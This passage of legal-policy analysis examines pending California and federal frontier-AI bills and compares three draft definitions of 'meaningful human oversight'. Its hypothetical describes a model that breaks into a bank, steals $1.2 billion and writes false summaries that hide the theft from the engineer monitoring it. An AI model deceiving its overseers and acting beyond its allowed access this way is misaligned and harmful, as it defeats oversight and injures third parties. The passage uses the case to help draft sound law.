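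Governor Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 go much further. According to Newsroom America, they would require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

"Recursive self-improvement" would need a careful definition because sources use different tests for it. Newsroom America describes it as a model designing its own successor "without human input", while Ziosi describes it as AI fully automating AI research and development. Kaplan writes of avoiding recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". A process can have human input but no oversight, for example if an engineer tells a model to build a better version of itself and then leaves it unsupervised. A developer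 could escape a definition based on input by having somebody type one instruction. A definition based on oversight would be harder to avoid, but it would bring in the disputes over what makes oversight meaningful.

On 7 December 2026 Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rename and rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the main changes as a threshold of 10^25 operations, evaluators working inside the companies, stronger enforcement, and treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix technical problems. A companion bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research and could limit how fast capabilities advance. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package also includes a temporary moratorium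 on self-improving AI.

AB 1 would add recursive self-improvement to the definition of "catastrophic risk," so the term would also cover a way of developing AI that might injure nobody. A court would very probably apply the new definition as written. But because that definition would be further from the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic," a developer would have a better chance than it has now of using the word to narrow the definition's unclear parts.

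An amendment can also affect cases about earlier events. When a legislature changes a law's wording, courts often presume that it meant to change the law's effect, so a company could cite AB 1 as evidence that the old Act did not cover self-improvement. But in *Western Security Bank v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Supreme Court accepted that an amendment may instead clarify what a law already meant. Drafters can reduce the doubt by stating whether they intend to change the law or clarify it, though judges don't have to agree.

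### The federal bills

Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

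Risk terms would matter more under these bills than under SB 53, because a finding of danger could keep a product off the market. The regulator would probably interpret the terms first. After *Loper Bright*, whether the statute lets the regulator define them might matter more than the definition itself. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule may offer a way to avoid some of the difficulty. If the final text keeps that approach, a court would ask what the developer intended without first having to decide whether the harm was catastrophic.

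### One clause in three versions

SB 53's phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" shows how much the choice of wording can matter. Here are three possible replacements:

1. **Technical:** conduct during which no person received a record of the model's actions at least once an hour and could halt the model within five minutes.
2. **Ordinary:** conduct that nobody was watching and able to stop.
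3. **Mixed:** conduct without meaningful human oversight. Oversight is meaningful only if a person has accurate information about the conduct in time to prevent serious harm, understands it, and has the authority and practical ability to stop the model. The Office of Emergency Services may set time limits for particular uses by regulation.

Suppose a frontier model manages a logistics company's computers over a weekend. An engineer receives a summary of its actions every half hour, reads each one and could stop the model within a minute. But the model writes the summaries, and while it steals $1.2 billion through a series of break-ins at a bank, it describes the break-ins as routine network tests.

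Under the technical version, the developer would probably persuade a court that there was oversight, because the engineer received a record on time and could have halted the model. The state would reply that a false summary is not a record of the model's actions, but people commonly call a ledger with false entries a record. The theft would then fall outside this part of the definition, even though nobody knew about it.

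The outcome is uncertain under the ordinary version. The developer would point out that the engineer had watched all weekend, and the state would answer that she had watched the reports and not the model. A court would be slightly more likely to agree with the state, because the clause is about the conduct, but it might hesitate to hold that such a careful employee was not watching.

The state would very probably win under the mixed version. The engineer had the authority and ability to stop the model but lacked accurate information about what it was doing.

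The technical version can also fail in the other direction. An engineer might watch her system's every action live and understand all of it, but need six minutes to shut the system down. She could still easily prevent a theft that takes two days.

| Version | False summaries | Six-minute shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Probably oversight | No oversight |
| Ordinary | Uncertain | Oversight |
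| Mixed | No oversight | Oversight |

The mixed version is longer and has its own unclear word, "accurate". If the summaries had been true but left out the break-ins, the developer would argue that everything in them was correct, and the court would have to decide whether an omission can make information inaccurate. The court would probably hold that it can, since the information is meant to let a person prevent serious harm. The Office could then add numerical limits where speed matters most, such as a maximum shutdown time for models that can move money.
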